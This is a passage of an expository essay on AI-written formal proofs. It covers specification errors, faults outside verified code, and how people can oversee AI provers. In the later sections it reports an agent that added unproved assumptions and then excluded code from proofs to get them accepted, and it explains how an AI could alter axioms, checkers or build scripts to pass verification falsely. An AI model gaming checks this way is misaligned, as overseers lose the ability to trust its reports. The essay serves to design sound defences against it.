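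These mismatches do not make the formal theorem false. Lean checks every step from the axioms to the final statement, and the weaker lemma is evidently strong enough for the Lean proof. Bastounis and colleagues accept this, but object that the Lean code cannot show that the written argument is correct. To demonstrate this, they gave an AI model a false proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1, and asked for that argument in Lean. The false proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The model returned a valid proof using the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so Lean confirmed the claim even though the written proof was wrong.

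For someone who only wants to run a program, a document explaining why the code works is the equivalent of the written proof. An error in the document does not affect the theorem about the code, though it could mislead the next person who changes the code.

A mistranslated statement is worse, because people rely on statements directly. In spring 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Lean users soon objected. Jack McCarthy examined one book for which Meta claimed in its paper that 56% of the target statements had been formalised, and he could not find one without a fatal error. Meta had used other AI models to check that the translations were faithful.

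### How well AI writes specifications

Many benchmark results for AI provers do not measure this skill. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) tests provers on five collections of verification problems but fixes every theorem statement in advance. *CLEVER* (2025) measures it with 161 small programming problems. A model reads a description in English, writes a specification in Lean, and must prove it equivalent to a hidden reference specification written by a person. The model then writes the function and proves that it meets the reference specification.

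In the original evaluation of the CLEVER benchmark, the best systems completed one problem out of 161. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) repeated the test with three newer AI agents and more time. Their paper, *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, first released as *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, reports that much of the remaining difficulty came from the benchmark, where 80 of the 161 human-written references were arguably wrong. CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted all of these findings.

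The table shows how many of the agents' specifications succeeded in at least one of two runs. A "valid" specification is a defensible reading of the English description. The last column covers the 157 problems whose fixed parts have no defects. It counts those where the agent wrote a valid specification and proved its own code correct against it.

| Model | Valid specification | Proved equivalent to the reference | Valid specification and proved code |
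|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 158 (98%) | 62 (39%) | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 | 150 (93%) | 60 (37%) | 90% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 140 (87%) | 46 (29%) | 75% |

The first column is the weakest evidence because the agents themselves judged which specifications were valid, though Sosso and colleagues checked Claude's judgements and found them reliable. The problems are also short, single functions. Even so, these models apparently wrote better specifications for them than the people who built the benchmark did.

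Where the references misused Lean, the most common mistake was writing "P and Q" where the description meant "if P, then Q", which affected 15 problems. Suppose a function should return the largest number in a list, provided the list is not empty. A careless specification might require that

the list is not empty and the result is its largest member.

For an empty list, no result can make this true, so no function meets the specification and the checker rejects every correct program. Of the 80 faulty references, 48 contained mistakes in their use of Lean, and another 21 reflected a misreading of the English. Almost all the errors in Claude's own specifications were about meaning, most often a missing requirement.

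Claude proved code correct against 34 of the 81 flawed entries, a count that includes one problem with a faulty helper definition. Someone who saw only the accepted proofs would have had no reason to suspect these specifications. Claude succeeded on 13 of the 17 entries where the fault made the specification weaker, compared with 21 of the other 64.

### Ways to check a specification

People can test a specification much as they test a program. For max(2, 3), the specification should accept the answer 3 and reject the answer 2. It should also reject 2,147,483,647, the largest number a 32-bit signed integer can hold. The earlier incomplete specification, which required only that the result be at least a and at least b, accepts that number, so it fails the test. Testing only right answers would have missed the fault, so a good test set needs wrong answers too.

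Sosso and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which automatically generated tests flagged only 18 of CLEVER's 161 problems, 16 of them because the specification was too weak. Testing CLEVER is difficult partly because its specifications are deliberately written in a form that Lean cannot evaluate by calculation alone, so checking an example may require a proof.

A second method is to prove consequences that ought to follow from the specification. The larger of a and a is a, so a good specification of max should imply that max(a, a) = a. The complete specification implies this because it requires the result to equal one of the inputs, while the incomplete one does not, since it also allows a function that always returns the largest number. The proof has to start from the specification alone, because a proof that uses the code shows only that this particular code behaves well. This method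 is stronger than testing because one theorem covers every input, but someone still has to think of the right consequence. For lean-zip, a useful one would be that compressing a file of a million zeros makes it smaller, which does not follow from the main theorem.

Developers should also show that the specification's conditions can be met. That means giving at least one input that satisfies its assumptions, and proving that every permitted input has an acceptable result. This catches the "and" error above, as well as theorems that hold only because their assumptions contradict each other. CLEVER needed such a check itself. It treats specifications P and Q as equivalent if every function f satisfies

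(P holds for f on every input) ↔ (Q holds for f on every input).

If no function can meet either specification, both sides of the equivalence are always false, so it holds whatever P and Q were supposed to mean. Claude proved two such empty equivalences. Sosso and colleagues suggest ruling these out by requiring a working program that meets each specification. This check doesn't catch specifications that are too weak, though, such as a compressor specification that a do-nothing program meets.

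The method with the best evidence behind it is to have two people or AI systems separately write specifications from the same description, then use a proof assistant to test whether the two are equivalent. When Claude tried to prove code correct against CLEVER's reference specifications, it noticed faults in only 44 of the 81 flawed entries. Comparing specifications exposed most of the rest. The other two agents together flagged 77 of the 81, and Sosso and colleagues had not used those agents' results to compile the list of flawed entries.

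Specifications can disagree without anyone having made a mistake. For 13 problems with sound references, no agent-written specification in Claude's runs matched the reference, because the description allowed more than one reading. Many of these differences concerned which inputs the function had to handle. Asking Claude to list every reasonable reading helped little, as only 15 of 290 candidates across 105 problems matched the reference. The person who wants the program has to choose between the readings, and the comparison helps by showing them that there is a choice.

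Agreement is weaker evidence, since both authors may misread the description in the same way, as the programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment sometimes did. On one CLEVER problem, GPT-5.4's specification repeated the mistake in the reference specification, and the two were provably equivalent. Test cases supplied in a later run exposed the error. Separate authors and concrete examples are therefore worth using together.

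All of these methods work better if the part that people must read is short. That part includes the definitions behind the theorem, so the length of the theorem alone is a poor guide to the work involved, as Axiom's 5,600 lines show. Using definitions from a library that experts have already reviewed reduces the work. De Moura suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification and having an AI prove that a faster program gives the same results. For lean-zip, the specification could be a simple decoder that follows the DEFLATE standard line by line. It would take longer to read than the main theorem, but a proof that the faster decoder matches it would establish far more.

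One specification can sometimes serve many tasks. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes how AI translated all 1,276 statements of a textbook from Rocq to Lean. The company defined once what a correct translation is and checked every result against that definition automatically. It reports that this took about two person-days of human effort, compared with an estimated 2.75 person-years by hand. The method needs an original that people already trust, because a faithful translation preserves the original's mistakes.

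## Faults outside the proof, and where human oversight should go

Even a specification that captures exactly what people want protects them only if the rest of the trusted base is also correct. Two studies searched finished verified software for faults. Neither found code that violated a property proved about it, but both found serious faults outside the proofs.

### Three verified distributed systems

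A distributed system can keep copies of the same data on several servers, so that the service survives if one crashes. The servers follow a protocol, a set of rules for keeping the copies in agreement, which is hard to implement correctly. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, whose developers had verified their implementation of the protocol. IronFleet is written mainly in Dafny, while Verdi and Chapar are written mainly in Rocq and extracted to OCaml.

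Fonseca and colleagues read the code and specifications, then ran the systems while a tool duplicated network packets, interrupted disk writes and returned spurious errors. They also checked whether bugs known from one system, verified or not, occurred in the others. They found 16 bugs: 11 in the interface between the proved code and the network, disk and memory, two in specifications, and three in verification tools. They spent more than eight months looking for mistakes in the protocols and found none.

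Most of the interface bugs came from wrong assumptions about the operating system or the network. Verdi's server relied on one call to the operating system returning a client's whole request, so a request that arrived in pieces could crash it. Verdi also saved a snapshot of its data every 1,000 events, but it erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps lost the data.

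Chapar's proof assumed a network that delivers every message exactly once, but its interface code used UDP, a protocol that may drop or repeat packets. Suppose a client stores "NA" under a key and then replaces it with "Request", and a second client answers with "Reply". If the network repeats the packet for the first update, a server may apply it again and overwrite "Request" with "NA". A third client then sees the reply but not the request that prompted it. Chapar's developers had set out to prevent this kind of inconsistency.

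One fault was in code that Rocq had generated from a proved function. The code ran out of stack memory when a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The function's proof was still valid, because Rocq's logic does not model stack limits.

The specification bugs were harder to notice because the systems worked. IronFleet's specification did not require each request to take effect only once. The code removed duplicate requests, but Fonseca and colleagues disabled this by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. A payment system built on the altered program could process one payment twice. IronFleet's developers already knew about the omission and did not consider it a bug, because they had a different interpretation of the property they had proved. In Chapar, an assertion tested the wrong variable and could never fail.

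The worst tool bug was in NuBuild, which ran the Dafny verifier for IronFleet. NuBuild parsed the verifier's output only as far as the error count. If the prover crashed, that count was zero and the crash notice came later in the output, so NuBuild accepted and built any program, even one that asserted a contradiction. This happened in practice because the distribution combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, which kept the prover from starting.

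For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs among 555. They warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems had far more features and users. Their study shows that a few hundred lines of interface code can cause most of the problems in a system with tens of thousands of lines. It cannot show that the operating system, the core of the verifier and the hardware are safe, because they deliberately left those out and their sample of verified systems was small. IronFleet, which had the fewest unproved components, had no interface bugs. Tests that Fonseca and colleagues aimed only at the unproved parts detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

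### A hundred million test runs on lean-zip

In April 2026 Kiran Gopinathan had Claude test lean-zip by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically altered inputs and watching for crashes and memory errors. He first removed the theorems, the documentation and the links to the original C library, so that Claude would not learn that the code came with proofs and give up early. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, for a total of about 106 million executions.

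They found no memory fault in the proved code. They did find one in Lean's runtime, which set aside 24 + n bytes of memory to store n bytes of data. Arithmetic on a 64-bit machine wraps round at 2⁶⁴, so for the largest possible n, 2⁶⁴ − 1, the runtime set aside only

24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) − 2⁶⁴ = 23 bytes,

and then allowed up to n bytes of data into that space. A ZIP file of 156 bytes that claimed an enormous size was enough to trigger the fault, which affected every version of Lean up to then. According to Lean (2026), version 4.29.1, released on 14 April, fixed it and added checks that should turn similar overflows into crashes.

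The other fault was in lean-zip's archive reader, which no theorem covers. The reader took a file's size from the archive's header and requested that much memory without checking it against the archive's actual length. A false size made the program run out of memory and crash. The ordinary unzip program does this check.

Finding no faults in the proved code is weaker evidence for the theorems than it may seem from the number of runs. Lean manages memory itself and guards access to arrays, so even unproved Lean code seldom has memory faults, and Claude credited Lean's type system in its own summary. The fuzzers also looked for crashes and memory errors, so they could have missed a decompressor that produced the wrong file without crashing. The location of the two faults is more informative, because both were in code that no proof covered, as were the compiler bugs that Csmith found in CompCert.

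### What four projects leave to trust

The survey *QED at Large* (2020) repeats a useful division of the trusted base into formal models, such as a model of a processor; components with no formal model, such as a linker; and the tools that check the proofs. Each kind needs different evidence. Engineers can compare a model with the real thing, test or isolate a component that has no model, and recheck a proof with another tool.

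The table lists what people still have to trust in each of the four main projects. The CakeML column applies to programs compiled inside HOL4, and the seL4 column applies to the 32-bit Arm version with a checked binary.

| | Milawa | CakeML | CompCert | seL4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | higher-order logic | higher-order logic | Rocq's logic and three added axioms | higher-order logic |
| Checker | HOL4 and the software that runs it | HOL4 and the software that runs it | Rocq's proof kernel | Isabelle/HOL; for the binary, also HOL4, two solvers and unproved tools |
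| Specification | meaning of Milawa's formulas and of its output | the property proved about the program | definitions of C and of assembly language | the kernel's abstract specification and security properties |
| Compiler and runtime | C and assembly code that starts Jitawa | linking and start-up code | extraction, OCaml, unproved front end and printing code, assembler, linker | handwritten assembly, boot code, loading |
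| Interfaces | C routines for input and output, operating system | C code that connects to the operating system | external OCaml functions, conventions for calling other compilers' code | devices that write to memory directly, cache management |
| Hardware | model of x86 instructions, processor | model of the chosen processor, the processor itself | model of each processor's instructions, the processor itself | model of Arm, processor, memory, timing |

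The four projects differ little in the top two rows and most in the compiler and interface rows, where people have also found most of the faults outside specifications. A proof about one component does not by itself show that it works correctly with the components around it. For example, when a 64-bit register holds a 32-bit number, CompCert may assume that the unused half contains zeros, while another compiler may leave arbitrary bits there. If the other compiler's code calls a function compiled by CompCert, that function may calculate with the wrong number. Monniaux and Boulmé point out that nobody has formally verified that these conventions agree.

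Developers can sometimes avoid a weak point once someone has written it down. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes nuclear plant control software whose developers use CompCert but strictly avoid its unproved extensions.

The people who built these four systems had no reason to exploit the gaps, but an AI rewarded for passing the checks may have one, so for each row it also matters who could make the assumption fail.

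### A service that reads uploaded files

Suppose a company wants a service that accepts ZIP files from strangers, unpacks them and stores the contents. An AI writes the parser in Lean, proves it correct and drafts the specification. Write parse(x) for the result of reading an upload x, which is either an error or a list of named files. The draft has four requirements:

1. If x is a valid archive of the files F, parse(x) returns F.
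2. If x is not a valid archive, parse(x) returns an error.
3. The parser never requests more than L bytes of memory.
4. No file name that parse(x) returns leads outside the uploader's own folder.

Each requirement looks sensible, but no parser can meet all four. A valid archive may contain a file whose name leads into another customer's folder. Requirement 1 obliges the parser to return that file, but requirement 4 forbids it. A machine can expose the contradiction, because every attempt to prove the parser correct will fail, but a person has to decide which requirement to relax. The company would probably limit requirement 1 to archives that fit in memory and whose files have safe names, and require an error for all others.

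The third requirement would have prevented both of lean-zip's faults. The overflow in the runtime happens only on a request within 24 bytes of 2⁶⁴. If L is 100 million, a parser that meets the requirement never makes such a request, and the false size in the header leads to an error message instead of a crash. A proof about the parser can therefore stop hostile files from triggering a fault in the unproved runtime, but only if someone thought to require the limit. Since Lean's logic does not describe memory use, the developers would have to state the requirement in terms of the sizes that the parser passes to the runtime.

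Someone also has to decide what "valid" means. A ZIP archive normally records each file's name twice, once next to the data and once in a directory at the end. If the two disagree, a virus scanner that reads one and a parser that reads the other may examine different files. An AI can list such cases, but the company has to choose whether to reject them.

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a similar disagreement in a solver called Sundance. The solver ignored some commands in its input, including those that withdraw earlier assumptions, so it produced a valid proof about a different problem from the one in the file. A checker therefore has to read the original input itself.

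The table gives one way to divide the work for the upload service.

| Assumption | Who or what could break it | Evidence available | Who should check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The specification matches what the company wants | the AI that drafts it, or a vague request | example uploads with right and wrong results, proved consequences, a second draft | a person, using results from machines |
| The theorem and axioms are the approved ones | the AI | comparison with a protected copy | a machine |
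| The logic and checkers are sound | the AI, by exploiting a bug | several checkers, at least one of them proved correct | a machine, after experts have read the theorem about the checker |
| The program that runs is the one in the theorem | the AI, by substituting code, or a compiler bug | a ban on substitutions, tests of the compiled program against its definition | a machine |
| The runtime handles every request correctly | someone who uploads a hostile file | fuzzing, detectors for memory errors, updates | a machine |
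| The network and disk behave as the proof assumes | the AI that writes the connecting code, or a crash | tests with lost packets and interrupted writes | a person reads the code and a machine tests it |
| The operating system and hardware work | attackers, wear, design errors | manufacturers' lists of known errors, isolation from other programs | a person chooses and maintains them |

A person should review the connecting code because no theorem about parse(x) covers what happens to the files afterwards. If the service deletes a customer's old upload before the new one is safely on disk, it repeats Verdi's mistake. The connecting code may be only a few hundred lines long, so a person can read all of it, which they could not do with millions of lines of proof.

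### What the AI must not be able to change

Any machine check in the table is worthless if the AI can alter it. An AI that can edit the approved statement can delete the requirement about file names, and one that can edit the list of permitted axioms can add an axiom that every file name is safe. If the AI can choose the checker's version, it can pick an old one with a known bug, like the version of nanoda that accepted the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture.

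The build machinery matters just as much, because it runs the checkers and reports the result. An ordinary programming mistake in NuBuild made it approve every program, and an AI with access to a build script could do the same on purpose by changing a line or two.

Telling the AI to leave these things alone is not enough. *The Prover Is the Judge* describes a project in which an agent that could not prove some properties told the prover to assume them. The human supervisor caught this, and the agent's written instructions now forbid it. The agent stopped adding assumptions but began to exclude code from the proof in many places. Banning all exclusions would not have worked, because some code, such as the code that handles network connections, has to be outside the proof. The supervisor could instead approve each exclusion and keep the list of approved exclusions where the agent cannot edit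 it.

Philipp's project comes close to this arrangement. AI agents built checkers that confirm the answers of automated solvers, and no person read their code or proofs. A person reviewed each specification, and the system then blocked the agents writing the code from changing it. A "trust manifest" lists every unproved assumption and every trusted piece of code, and a tool rejects the work if the list and the code do not match. When Philipp planted defects to test these defences, the verified checkers stopped every attack on them, but the tools that enforce the rules had several gaps, which Philipp then closed.

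Those tools still run under the same operating-system account as the agents, so an agent might be able to switch them off. Philipp leaves outside protection to future work. For the upload service, the company should store the statement, the list of axioms and the checkers on a machine that the AI can send files to but cannot log in to, and run the final check there.

### One model in every role

Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs, and they attribute this to redundancy. A verified component can fail only if its code has a bug and the specification or the verifier has a matching fault that hides it. Such a match is unlikely when different people write the code and the specification, but an AI that misreads a standard and then writes both will put the same mistake in each.

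An example in *The Prover Is the Judge* shows how an error of this kind can survive. SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, derives its encryption keys by hashing four values in a fixed order:

shared secret, exchange hash, key label, session number.

The agent swapped the two in the middle. The prover accepted the code because the agent had proved only that it was free of run-time errors, and nobody had specified the order. The opening exchange also worked, since it does not use these keys. The mistake was discovered when the first encrypted packet failed against OpenSSH, a widely used program written by other people. If the agent had also written the other program, both could have contained the same swap and communicated without errors.

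The same agent-written collection included an encryption routine that was correct only for the smallest of several key sizes. It passed the official tests for that size and failed those for the larger ones. In both cases the useful evidence came from outside the project.

Philipp's agents almost all used the same model. Philipp calls their reviews independent because the agents worked separately and could not see one another's output, but concedes that this does not make their errors independent. Shared errors are less dangerous in proofs, because different kernels and solvers check the proofs. Specifications, reviews and trusted code that reads input files have no such protection, so Philipp suggests giving one role in each pair to a model from another family.

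Review by another copy of the same model can still be valuable. One of Philipp's specifications went through six such reviews, and four of them found faults that would have let false claims through, even though the agents' validation program had reported complete success each time. The agents' tests were less reliable. In another part of the project, a reviewer made 18 deliberate changes to code that no person had read, and the tests missed 15 of them, including one that confused "greater than" with "greater than or equal to".

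These results show what the reviewers caught, but not what every copy of the model missed. The upload service should therefore use some evidence that its AI did not produce, such as archives made by many existing programs, the output of established unzip tools, and a specification drafted by another company's model.

### How much people can read

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) proposes leaving people with two duties, saying what they want and reading what the AI has proved. An agent first interviews the person and records the answers. The specification should be written before the code, because one written afterwards may only describe what the code happens to do.

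Understanding what someone has proved can take a long time. Murray and van Oorschot (2018) report in *BP: Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects* that Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in formal verification, needed about a week to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to prepare two lectures on it. He needed that long even though the seL4 developers had documented their work unusually well. A company that receives a new AI-written theorem every day could not spend that much expert time on each one.

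The two duties also leave out the interfaces. In the study by Fonseca and colleagues, someone who fully understood every theorem would still have missed the 11 interface bugs unless they had also compared the theorems' assumptions with how networks and disks behave. People therefore need to read a theorem's assumptions as carefully as its conclusion, and make sure that someone has tested each assumption against the real system.

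### Can a proof reach the physical world?

The specification for the upload service covers files and memory. The company presumably also wants the service to harm nobody, but no requirement mentions people. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending proofs to such effects. Its approach combines a mathematical model of how an AI system affects the outside world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that model.

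The logic resembles refinement. Let W be everything that can happen in the real world when the system runs, M everything that can happen in the model, and Safe the set of acceptable outcomes. Then

if W ⊆ M and M ⊆ Safe, then W ⊆ Safe.

A proof assistant can check that every behavior the model allows is safe (M ⊆ Safe). Critics object that nobody can prove that the model covers everything the real system might do (W ⊆ M), because that is a claim about the world. Murray and van Oorschot had made the same basic argument about software security six years earlier. A proof is a deduction about a model, and claims about a real system rest on observation, so an observation can show that the model is wrong even though the theorem still holds.

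Suppose a program reads item i of a list only if i is less than the list's length. In a simple model of a processor, the program never reads memory beyond the end of the list. But many real processors guess the outcome of such a test and read ahead before they know it, which can leave traces of data from beyond the list in the processor's cache. The Spectre attack, which researchers disclosed in January 2018, exploits this behaviour. Anyone can now add it to the model, but researchers may later discover another such feature. The developers of seL4 write that "there will always be some bottom level of assumptions about the physical world".

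Supporters can reply that the model does not have to be accurate in every detail, as long as M includes everything in W, perhaps along with much else. Murray and van Oorschot give an example from Arm processors. Arm's manual leaves some results "unknown", and they may change from one moment to the next. One formal model gave all of them the same fixed value, so people could have used it to prove that an instruction always produces the same unknown result, which is false. A model that allowed any value would have avoided the error. Murray and van Oorschot thought the error was harmless for the security properties that researchers had proved with the fixed-value model.

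However, the more a model allows, the harder it is to prove that everything in it is safe. A realistic model of the upload service's customers would have to let them do almost anything with an unpacked file, including something harmful, so M ⊆ Safe would be false and no proof could exist. Even a broad model covers only the kinds of surprise its designers allowed for, and before 2018 few people would have thought to include Spectre.

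Both sides accept that a guarantee holds only relative to its model. They disagree about whether people can build models of the world broad enough to trust and still narrow enough for useful proofs. Engineers can compare a model of a processor's instructions with the chip millions of times. The critics have the stronger case when the model must describe how a society using an AI system behaves, because engineers cannot run comparable tests on it.

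Since 2024, AI has made long proofs much less work to produce, which removes one obstacle to the plan of Dalrymple and colleagues. But the largest AI-written proofs of 2026 are about mathematics and software, and they don't show that a model of the physical world is accurate. *Containment Verification* (2026) has a narrower target. It describes proofs that limit an AI system's external actions whatever the AI model outputs, assuming that every real effect passes through the interface in the proof. For the upload service, a comparable theorem would guarantee that the program writes only to the uploader's folder. People would still have to confirm that the program can't reach the disk except through that interface.
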